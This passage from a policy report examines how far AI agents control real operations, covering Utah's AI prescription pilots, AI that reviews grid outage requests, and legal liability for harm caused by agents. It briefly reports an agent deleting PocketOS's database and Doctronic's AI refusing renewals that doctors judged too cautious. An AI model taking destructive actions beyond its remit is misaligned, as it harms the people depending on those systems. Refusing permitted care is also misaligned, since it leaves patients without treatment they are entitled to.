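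Newer systems have done better. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 visits. In some of them, a language model checked the clinician's work and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study is good evidence for using a model as a second opinion, but the clinicians could reject any suggestion, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had acted alone.

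### When software becomes a medical device

US law exempts some advisory software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must advise a health professional rather than a patient, and must let that professional check the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026, saying it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

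Software that treats patients without a clinician doesn't appear to qualify for exemption from the FDA's device rules, because nobody checks its reasons. Its developer would normally have to tell the FDA what the software is for, who will use it and on which patients, and provide test results for that use. If a similar device is already on the market, the developer can compare the software with it. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need the fullest evidence, usually from clinical trials.

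In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The assessment is stricter for riskier decisions. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as logging and human oversight, although in December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the link between the Act and the medical device rules. EU rules can allow autonomy, as in 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a certificate for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

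Developers ordinarily have to go back to the regulator for each significant change to an approved model, but the FDA now lets them agree a change plan in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the developer will test each one and assesses the risks. For example, if the maker of an eye test wants it to work with a second camera, the plan might require a trial on several hundred eyes, with the same minimum accuracy as before. If the software passes, the maker can release the update without another application. Adding a different eye disease would probably change the purpose of the test and need a new review. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

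A general-purpose agent fits this system badly because it might book a scan, summarise a chart and suggest a dose, and no trial could cover everything a nurse might ask of it. As in banking, the seller may also rent the model from a developer that can replace it without following the seller's change plan.

Regulators allow some automatic treatment. In 2016, the FDA approved an insulin pump that adjusts a patient's background dose every few minutes without anyone confirming the change. The pump delivers one drug, relies on one main measurement and works within set limits. Developers of AI agents can come closer to this narrow design by having the agent handle the conversation and paperwork while a separate, certified tool makes the medical decision.

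### The eye test that needs no specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage from photographs with no doctor interpreting them. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

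The company's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of the eye disease, and the staff who took the pictures had no experience taking them. An independent reading centre examined more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

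The AI misses about 13 of every 100 patients who should see a specialist. Since the disease usually develops slowly, a repeat test a year later gives the clinic another chance to find it. A false alarm sends the patient to an unnecessary appointment.

The maker also accepted liability for the test's diagnostic performance and took out malpractice insurance. A doctor can still be liable for using the test on the wrong patients or ignoring a referral, but not for the test's reading.

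Even so, few patients had the test in its first five years. Medicare began paying for this kind of test under a dedicated billing code in 2021, but researchers searching a large US insurance database found only about 15,000 claims for it by mid-2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most need regular eye checks. The count is more than three years old and leaves out tests that clinics didn't bill separately, but it is far below the number of people who need checks.

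In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Poor results therefore don't explain clinics' limited use of the test, and money is a likelier reason. A clinic that tests five patients a week at around $45 each earns roughly $11,000 a year, which has to pay for a camera, the software and staff time. Certification and clear liability made the test possible but didn't give clinics much reason to buy it.

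### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI has renewed prescriptions since January 2026. It can renew about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, and each renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a doctor's blog.

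The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The AI is not allowed to start a treatment, change one or handle controlled drugs.

In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the AI drafts prescriptions but has no operational control over them. The pilot was still in that phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that was the plan rather than how the pilot was operating.

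In the second phase, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it afterwards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state first allowed this step after 250 renewals in total, but now requires 250 within each group of medicines, as well as its own approval. Counting by group is a big improvement, because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets are very little evidence of how well the AI handles antidepressants. After another 1,000 renewals in the group, doctors check only a sample.

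Doctronic's first five months look reassuring. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

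However, the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either, so agreement can be high even when both are wrong. The State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a fair standard for judgement but doesn't address missing information.

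Later figures are less favourable: Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to data that local journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. Some of the other requests may have come from patients who gave up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, so the AI didn't necessarily fail on all of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, this happened in at least 2% of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

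The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents as of about three months into the pilot, though outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure in later phases.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, with two doctors, and a looser last stage, with a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. To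 leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.

Nolla's AI can prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The pilot is too new to show how patients fare.

### How many cases are enough?

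A run of cases with no serious errors is limited evidence that an AI is safe. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a record with no serious errors can't rule out rates below that.

| Cases without a serious error | When a pilot reaches this number | Error rate that could still be true |
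|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first phase, for one group of medicines | 1.2% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second phase, for one group | 0.24% |

An AI with a serious error rate of 1.2% would make 1,200 serious errors if it renewed 100,000 prescriptions for heart drugs. The acne pilot's numbers are smaller but easier to defend, since a wrongly chosen cream rarely does lasting harm. The risk depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new, even though renewing a prescription sounds more cautious than writing a new one.

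Before doctors stop approving every renewal in advance and start reviewing only a sample, some of them should assess the same patients as the AI, with access to the full medical record and without seeing the AI's answer. The change also requires evidence about patients' health. The state could compare blood tests, hospital admissions and missed doses between patients whose prescriptions the AI renews and similar patients who renew in the usual way. The comparison might favour the AI, because busy surgeries also renew prescriptions without much thought, and patients who run out of blood pressure tablets are at risk too.

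Sampling finds repeated mistakes more reliably than isolated ones. An audit of a random 10% of prescriptions has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad one. If the same fault affects 20 patients, the audit has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

Earlier reviews of the AI wouldn't fully apply after Doctronic changed it. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. The state should require new reviews after any such change, much as an FDA change plan would.

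### What doctors object to

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the pilot began. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that other medical professionals had vetted the plan. That answers the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's objection to what happens later, when doctors review fewer renewals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

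The Utah Academy of Family Physicians also said it had "significant concerns" about the pilot, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But Lance Downing, a doctor at Stanford, told the magazine he did not see the pilot as a major worry.

The most specific criticism is that the AI may not have access to patients' blood test results. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from Utah's AI office examines whether to require access to patients' records and how often human prescribers work without them. The state has since listed better access to records among its improvements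 to the pilot.

### Whose licence is at risk?

In a malpractice case, a court usually asks whether the doctor did what a reasonable colleague would have done. This encourages doctors to treat AI as a second opinion, because a doctor who harms a patient by following an AI's unusual advice is harder to defend in court than one who ignores its good advice and follows normal practice. If most doctors come to rely on such tools, ignoring them may become legally riskier than using them.

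The standard is harder to apply when no doctor looked at the case. In Utah, every AI prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. After a pilot's first stage, that doctor may be responsible for prescriptions they saw only afterwards or never saw. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the call for suspension, argues that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equal responsibility.

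Patients may also have trouble getting compensation. Doctronic's agreement with Utah preserved their right to sue, but its terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. Utah has since tightened its requirements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output. No court has yet tested these arrangements. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says judges haven't settled who is liable, mostly because they haven't been asked to.

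Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but not the FDA's federal authority over devices. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue, but a hospital's lawyers are unlikely to approve a prescribing service that depends on a signal the agency could withdraw.

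### Committees, record systems and payment

Before a hospital lets an AI change treatment, several groups have to agree, typically including its doctors, pharmacists, security staff and lawyers. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance that recommends testing AI locally and monitoring it after launch. The sepsis system's poor results in Michigan show why hospitals shouldn't rely on a vendor's figures. But a small hospital may not have the time or staff for local testing.

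The agent also has to work with the hospital's record system. Epic supplies more than 40% of US acute-care hospitals, and in August 2025 it announced its own AI assistants for patients, clinicians and billing staff. US rules require certified record systems to let approved apps read standard patient data, but don't require them to let an outside agent order a drug. Hospitals that use Epic will therefore find it easier to switch on Epic's agents than to connect a rival's, even if the rival's are better.

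Payment rules favour visits and procedures over automated decisions. A clinic can bill for a doctor's appointment, but it may lose that fee if an agent safely makes the visit unnecessary. In December 2025, Medicare announced a programme that would pay for results in managing chronic conditions, which would give providers more reason to automate routine care.

Doctronic avoids most of these obstacles by charging patients directly. It doesn't need a hospital committee, an Epic connection or an insurer, which is a large part of why AI prescribing reached patients at home before hospital wards. But a hospital's record system would have given it the blood tests and doctors' notes that critics say it lacks.

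## Why do power-grid control rooms keep a person in charge of switching?

Control rooms keep a person in charge of switching because a wrong switch can black out a city or kill a line worker, and because the operator usually has several minutes to decide. Machines already do the jobs that are too fast for people, using fixed rules that engineers can test. AI agents in control rooms mostly assist staff. California's grid operator, for example, uses them to review maintenance requests, but they can't open or close a circuit breaker.

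Software has more freedom at the edge of the grid, where it sells power from batteries and adjusts home devices without a certified operator. AI agents will probably gain operational control there first. Each device is small, but thousands acting at once can affect the grid as much as a large power station.

### From milliseconds to minutes

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If a tree touches a power line, a protection relay trips a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. If the grid loses a power station, its frequency falls, and the remaining stations automatically raise their output over the next few seconds.

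Automatic generation control (AGC) then corrects what is left of the imbalance. Every few seconds, a computer works out how far its area is from balance and sends power stations new targets. The formula for this "area control error" is roughly:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the number of megawatts (MW) by which the area should respond to a change of one hertz. Suppose an area is scheduled to export 500 MW but is exporting 450, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and β is 1,000. The error is −50 − 20 = −70 MW, so AGC signals power stations to produce another 70 MW.

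People work on a slower timescale. Market software handles dispatch, typically recalculating every five minutes which power stations should run and at what level, and an operator can override it. Operators also control switching, which means opening or closing breakers to take lines and other equipment in or out of service.

| Job | Usual timescale | Who or what acts | What an AI agent could do |
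|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Under a second | Relay with fixed settings | Suggest settings to an engineer beforehand |
| AGC | Seconds | Computer with a fixed formula | Look for faulty sensor readings |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Market software, supervised by an operator | Recommend changes or make them |
| Switching | Minutes to hours | Certified operator | Draft a switching plan or carry it out |
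| Maintenance planning | Days to months | Engineers and outage reviewers | Check requests or approve them |

A language model can take several seconds to answer, which is far too slow for a relay, and automatic generation control (AGC) already has a formula that works. An agent would be more useful for switching and planning, but people are usually fast enough for those. RC West, an arm of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States. According to CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), once an operator declares that one more failure could cause widespread outages, staff have 30 minutes to fix the problem.

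Even some drastic actions are automatic, but people decide when it is safe to leave the automation on. If the main link between California and Oregon opens unexpectedly, an automatic scheme splits the western grid in two to stop the failure from spreading. Engineers designed it for rare combinations of failures. When a single ordinary failure would be enough to trigger it, RC West's operators must have it switched off and cut the flow on the link to 600 MW, compared with a normal southbound limit of 5,100 MW.

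### Why a wrong switch is hard to undo

An operator can close a breaker again in seconds, but the damage may already have spread. Suppose three identical lines carry 570 MW into a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW. If an operator opens one for repairs, the other two carry 285 MW each, which is within their limits. But if one of those fails, the last line has to carry all 570 MW. Its relay may then disconnect it, cutting power to the city. Operators therefore check whether the grid could survive another failure before they switch anything.

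Switching can also kill people directly, because an operator who believes a line is clear may energize it while a crew is still working on it. Staff isolate and tag equipment before work begins, and they repeat spoken instructions back to each other. For the most critical planned outages, RC West also requires the line's owner to phone for verbal approval within the 30 minutes before starting, even if the outage was scheduled weeks earlier.

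Keeping a person in charge of switching doesn't guarantee that a grid will avoid blackouts. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without alerting the operators, who for more than an hour didn't realise how serious the problems on their lines were. Operators' judgement depends on the information that software gives them, so an AI agent that only gives advice can still contribute to a blackout.

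### California's outage-review agents

Owners of power stations and lines must ask the grid operator before taking equipment out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro writes that RC West receives more than 500 requests for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built CAISO's agents and sells the technology.

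Each night, an agent analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks each one against grid models, likely market effects and past outages, then flags anything unusual for staff to review in the morning. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and send alerts about critical outages. None of these agents has operational control, although Khuhro calls some of them "autonomous". They only analyse, monitor and advise, and reviewers keep final authority.

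The software takes eight minutes, but Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours of staff work remain, or how often the agents miss a dangerous request. When an audience member at an industry conference asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI results with conventional methods and keeping people in the loop. But reviewers who concentrate on the flagged requests may not catch one that the agent wrongly passed. Doctors reviewing Doctronic's prescription renewals faced a similar problem because they saw only what the AI had asked the patient.

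CAISO itself has described more limited uses. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, its chief executive, Mainzer (2025), describes a pilot that uses language models to help manage planned maintenance requests. At a May 2026 meeting, CAISO told utilities that RC West was testing an AI tool to monitor the next day's generating capacity. Neither document includes the eight-minute figure, although Khuhro attributes it to a CAISO employee's presentation at the conference. Khuhro also says the agents are now in daily use, which is plausible because the conference took place after the May meeting.

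The project was slow by software standards. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI spent several months interviewing more than 200 CAISO staff, and that operators then tested each agent separately. CAISO already used other OATI software, which made integration easier. The agents run in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's data. A utility that starts with a new supplier would probably take longer.

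### What security agencies advise

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment. Following the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

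The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site's computers into levels, from the machinery up to the office.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and motors | Collecting data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect faults or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Early warnings of equipment problems |
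| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

Conventional predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. An agent on the office network can plan a transformer repair, but it can't switch off the transformer unless someone connects the agent to the lower levels.

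The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can produce plausible but false answers. The agencies mean physical safety, so the warning covers a decision to energise a line but not a summary of maintenance records. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

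The word "limit" still allows AI some control. If AI does change how equipment operates, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in. They also want a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They prefer that the control network send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route into that network.

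A utility could follow all of this advice and still let an agent make small adjustments within fixed limits. The advice isn't legally binding, but a utility that ignored it would have trouble explaining why to a regulator after an accident.

### Certified people and uncertified software

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, requires grid companies to staff their main real-time control positions with certified operators. These operators must pass an exam and keep up their training, and an AI agent can't hold the certificate.

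The certification requirement doesn't ban automation, though. It keeps a responsible person in the control room but doesn't specify how many decisions that person has to approve. Automatic generation control (AGC), for example, changes the output of power stations all day under a certified operator's supervision, without needing approval for each change. A company could try to use an agent on the same basis.

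NERC's cybersecurity standards are a more practical obstacle. They require companies to control who and what can connect to important grid systems, and to authorise and document software changes. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. These rules suit a program that changes twice a year much better than a cloud-based model that its developer may replace at short notice. OATI's use of its own data centres is one solution. Khuhro says the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, is also exploring models that a utility can run on its own premises.

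Utilities may also struggle to audit an AI system. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it did and why. A log can record what the agent read and did, but its reasons are harder to establish, as with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a teaching demonstration by Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas. A simple model found 16 of the 21 points on a grid at risk of voltage problems. That could be useful as an extra warning but not as a basis for switching. The demonstration used one snapshot of a small test network, so it doesn't show what a commercial system can do.

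### Old equipment and slow purchasing

Many control systems rely on old equipment that lacks standard data formats, as CISA and its partners point out. A utility may also keep several models of its network that use different names for the same breaker.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory want to give agents a common vocabulary for grid data and let them use conventional engineering software, according to Khuhro. They found that language models can make up types of data or ignore instructions about how to search a database. In their design, an agent proposes an action, and a separate program calculates how power would flow afterwards and whether the grid could survive another failure.

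This is a promising route to more autonomy because the calculation doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. It still needs accurate data. If the database lists a closed breaker as open, the program may approve a plan that overloads a line. The physical check also doesn't show whether a repair crew has left the site.

Utilities are slow to buy because they are usually regulated monopolies. A state commission decides which costs they can recover from customers, and in many states they earn a profit on equipment they own but not on a software subscription. So a utility has less reason than a freight broker to buy an agent that saves a few hours of office work.

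The federal government has tried to make the decision easier. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, gives utilities a five-step method for assessing AI. The method ranks uses by how serious an error would be and how mature the technology is. The workbook also recommends involving operations, security and legal staff from the start, and beginning with small projects that use existing data. It treats AI as an assistant to people with operational expertise, not as their replacement.

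### What US regulators did in 2026

For several years, grid organisations have described AI in much the same way, as support for human operators. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations took this view. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give operators recommendations to help them decide faster. In March 2026, Dziho called AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators" and advised companies to fit it into NERC's existing standards.

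Since then, regulators have focused on how much electricity AI uses and how suddenly its data centres can disconnect. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert about large computing sites. In it, NERC asked grid companies 30 questions about their precautions, with answers due by August 3, according to a NERC planning paper (2026).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, then told NERC to write rules for these sites. NERC had already promised to file the first standards by the end of 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). NERC's definitions, which the grid operator PJM reproduced in its *Compliance Update* (2026), cover sites that train or run AI and sites that mine cryptocurrency.

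These measures apply to AI as a customer of the grid and don't establish when an agent may switch a line. A utility that wanted to allow that would have to work from standards written for people and conventional software. As with US banks, this uncertainty probably slows cautious organisations.

### Batteries, home devices and data centres

The owner of a large battery makes money by charging it when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Programs such as Tesla's Autobidder forecast prices, submit bids and control the battery. The market operator's software accepts or rejects each bid and sends back a target, which the battery follows without anyone approving each step.

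Mistakes in selling battery power usually cost the owner money and do little harm to anyone else. If a 100 MW battery sells for an hour at $50 per megawatt-hour and the price later reaches $300, the owner misses out on $25,000. The battery can recharge the same night. Battery storage is growing quickly. CAISO added 4,260 MW in 2025, according to Mainzer.

A virtual power plant does something similar with many small devices, such as home batteries, thermostats and car chargers. The consultancy Brattle found that more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 MW for two hours in a July 2025 test. The companies running the test sent instructions over the internet, and no operator had to contact each household.

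Data centres can help too, by delaying work that isn't urgent. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a group of AI chips by 25% for three hours. In June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules for large customers. The changes it wants include new transmission services for flexible customers, according to T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers*.

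Lighter rules make it easier to give AI agents control of home batteries. NERC's standards mainly cover lines at 100,000 volts or more and the larger power stations and batteries connected to them. A home battery falls well below that threshold, and a company that controls 100,000 of them may not need a certified operator. It still has to follow market rules, device safety standards and its contracts with utilities.

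| Bottleneck | Switching on the high-voltage grid | Home batteries in a virtual power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A regulated utility may need approval to recover the cost | A private company can buy the software itself |
| Liability | A mistake can black out other companies' customers | The company usually bears trading losses and penalties for failing to deliver |
| Certification | Certified operators and mandatory security standards | Device standards, but usually no certified operator |
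| Integration | Equipment of many ages in separate networks | Newer devices with internet connections |

Automatic control has clearly arrived first at the edge of the grid, but it doesn't necessarily involve AI agents. Most bidding programs pursue a fixed goal with a fixed set of actions, so they resemble trading algorithms more than agents that choose their own steps. There is little public evidence of agents built on language models running whole fleets.

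Still, a company could take the small next step of letting an agent decide each morning how cautious its battery trading should be, while conventional software sends bids within fixed limits. The agent would then have operational control over the strategy. This would not require changing a NERC standard, which is a good reason to expect agents to control batteries before transmission lines.

### When thousands of devices act together

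A home battery that supplies 5 kilowatts barely affects the grid, but 100,000 of them supply 500 megawatts (MW). If they all switch from charging to discharging at once, the result is a 1,000 MW swing, because the grid loses 500 MW of demand and gains 500 MW of supply.

Grid operators have already seen swings of that size from data centres. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports that more than 1,000 MW of computing load has disconnected within seconds, which can be too fast for operators to respond. AI agents weren't responsible. Data centres commonly have automatic equipment that switches them to backup power when the voltage dips, and many sites switching together can disturb the grid even if each is protecting itself sensibly.

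Shared settings once created a similar risk in Germany, where the grid runs at 50 hertz. Technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few installations, but by about 2011 there were enough to remove several gigawatts of generation at once. Germany had to change the settings on more than 300,000 of them.

AI agents could synchronise in less obvious ways. If several companies use the same model and the same price forecast, their agents may all decide to sell power at 6 p.m. and stop at 8. No agent would have made a mistake, and no company could see the total being sold. The pattern might appear only on an unusually hot day, which would make it harder to find in advance than a fixed setting listed in a manual.

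Simple limits would help. Britain already requires home car chargers to add a random delay, normally up to ten minutes, so they don't all start together. A grid operator could also limit how fast a fleet changes its output. At 20 MW a minute, a 1,000 MW swing would take 50 minutes, which would give people time to react. The limit would have to cover all the fleets in an area together, because ten companies each changing output by 20 MW a minute could produce the same swing in five minutes.

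Grid operators need to know what the devices are doing before they can set such a limit. PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) reports that NERC is drafting standards that would include the combined effect of small resources in operators' studies and real-time monitoring. Monitoring would show an operator that 100,000 batteries had begun to discharge, but the operator would still need a way to slow them down.

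## Who pays when an agent causes harm, and can the risk be insured?

The organisation that deploys an AI agent is usually the first to face a claim when the agent harms someone. It may recover little from the companies that supplied the agent, because their contracts limit what they owe. An injured outsider isn't bound by those contracts and can sue the deployer or any supplier, but may struggle to prove which one was at fault. Some insurers cover AI errors. Others have begun to exclude them, largely because one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once.

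### One burst pipe

Suppose a property manager in a European city uses an AI agent to handle repair requests and control the boilers in a block of flats. A software vendor built the agent on another company's language model. One January night, the agent misreads a message and turns off the heating in an empty flat, where a pipe freezes and bursts. Part of the ceiling below falls on a neighbour, whose injuries and ruined furniture come to €40,000. The water also does €60,000 of damage to a bakery on the ground floor.

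Contracts determine how the three companies share the loss. Software vendors often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the manager pays €500 a month and the cap is valid, the vendor owes the manager at most €6,000 of the €100,000. A similar cap may limit what the vendor can recover from the model's developer. Neither cap limits what the neighbour or the bakery can claim.

To win a negligence claim against the manager, the neighbour has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The neighbour has a good case if the manager let the agent turn off boilers in freezing weather with no minimum temperature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would be a weak defence for the manager to say nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way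 it happened. Frozen pipes are a predictable result of turning off the heating, whatever the agent's reason. A claim against the model's developer is harder, since the developer may not know that its model controls boilers.

Agency law determines when one party is bound by what another does on its behalf. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't owe anything to the person harmed, so courts tend to treat it as the deployer's tool. But the company that supplies the software can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge in 2024 let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't find Workday liable.

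Product liability lets a victim claim for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. US courts have not settled when it applies to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product and let claims about its design go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI involved a chatbot that misinformed a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

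In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

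The case is well known, but its legal weight is limited. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling "a low-level decision" and finds its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

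Moffatt also won on negligence, because the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. A company with a suitable contract term might too, since Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The case also involved only information, given to a customer who relied on it, whereas the neighbour under the burst pipe relied on nothing the agent said. The ruling therefore helps the neighbour mainly by rejecting the idea that software is responsible for its own conduct.

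### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

The neighbour would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The vendor's and developer's records would probably contain the best evidence, and a court can order a company to disclose it. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour shows that the defect or link is likely.

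Two provisions suit AI agents particularly well. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for example through an update it controls. It also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the victim.

The directive protects only people, though, and doesn't cover property used exclusively for business, so the bakery would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

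| Company | Neighbour's possible claims | Bakery's possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Property manager | Negligence | Negligence |
| Software vendor | Negligence, or a defective product | Mainly negligence |
| Model developer | Negligence, or a defective component | Mainly negligence |

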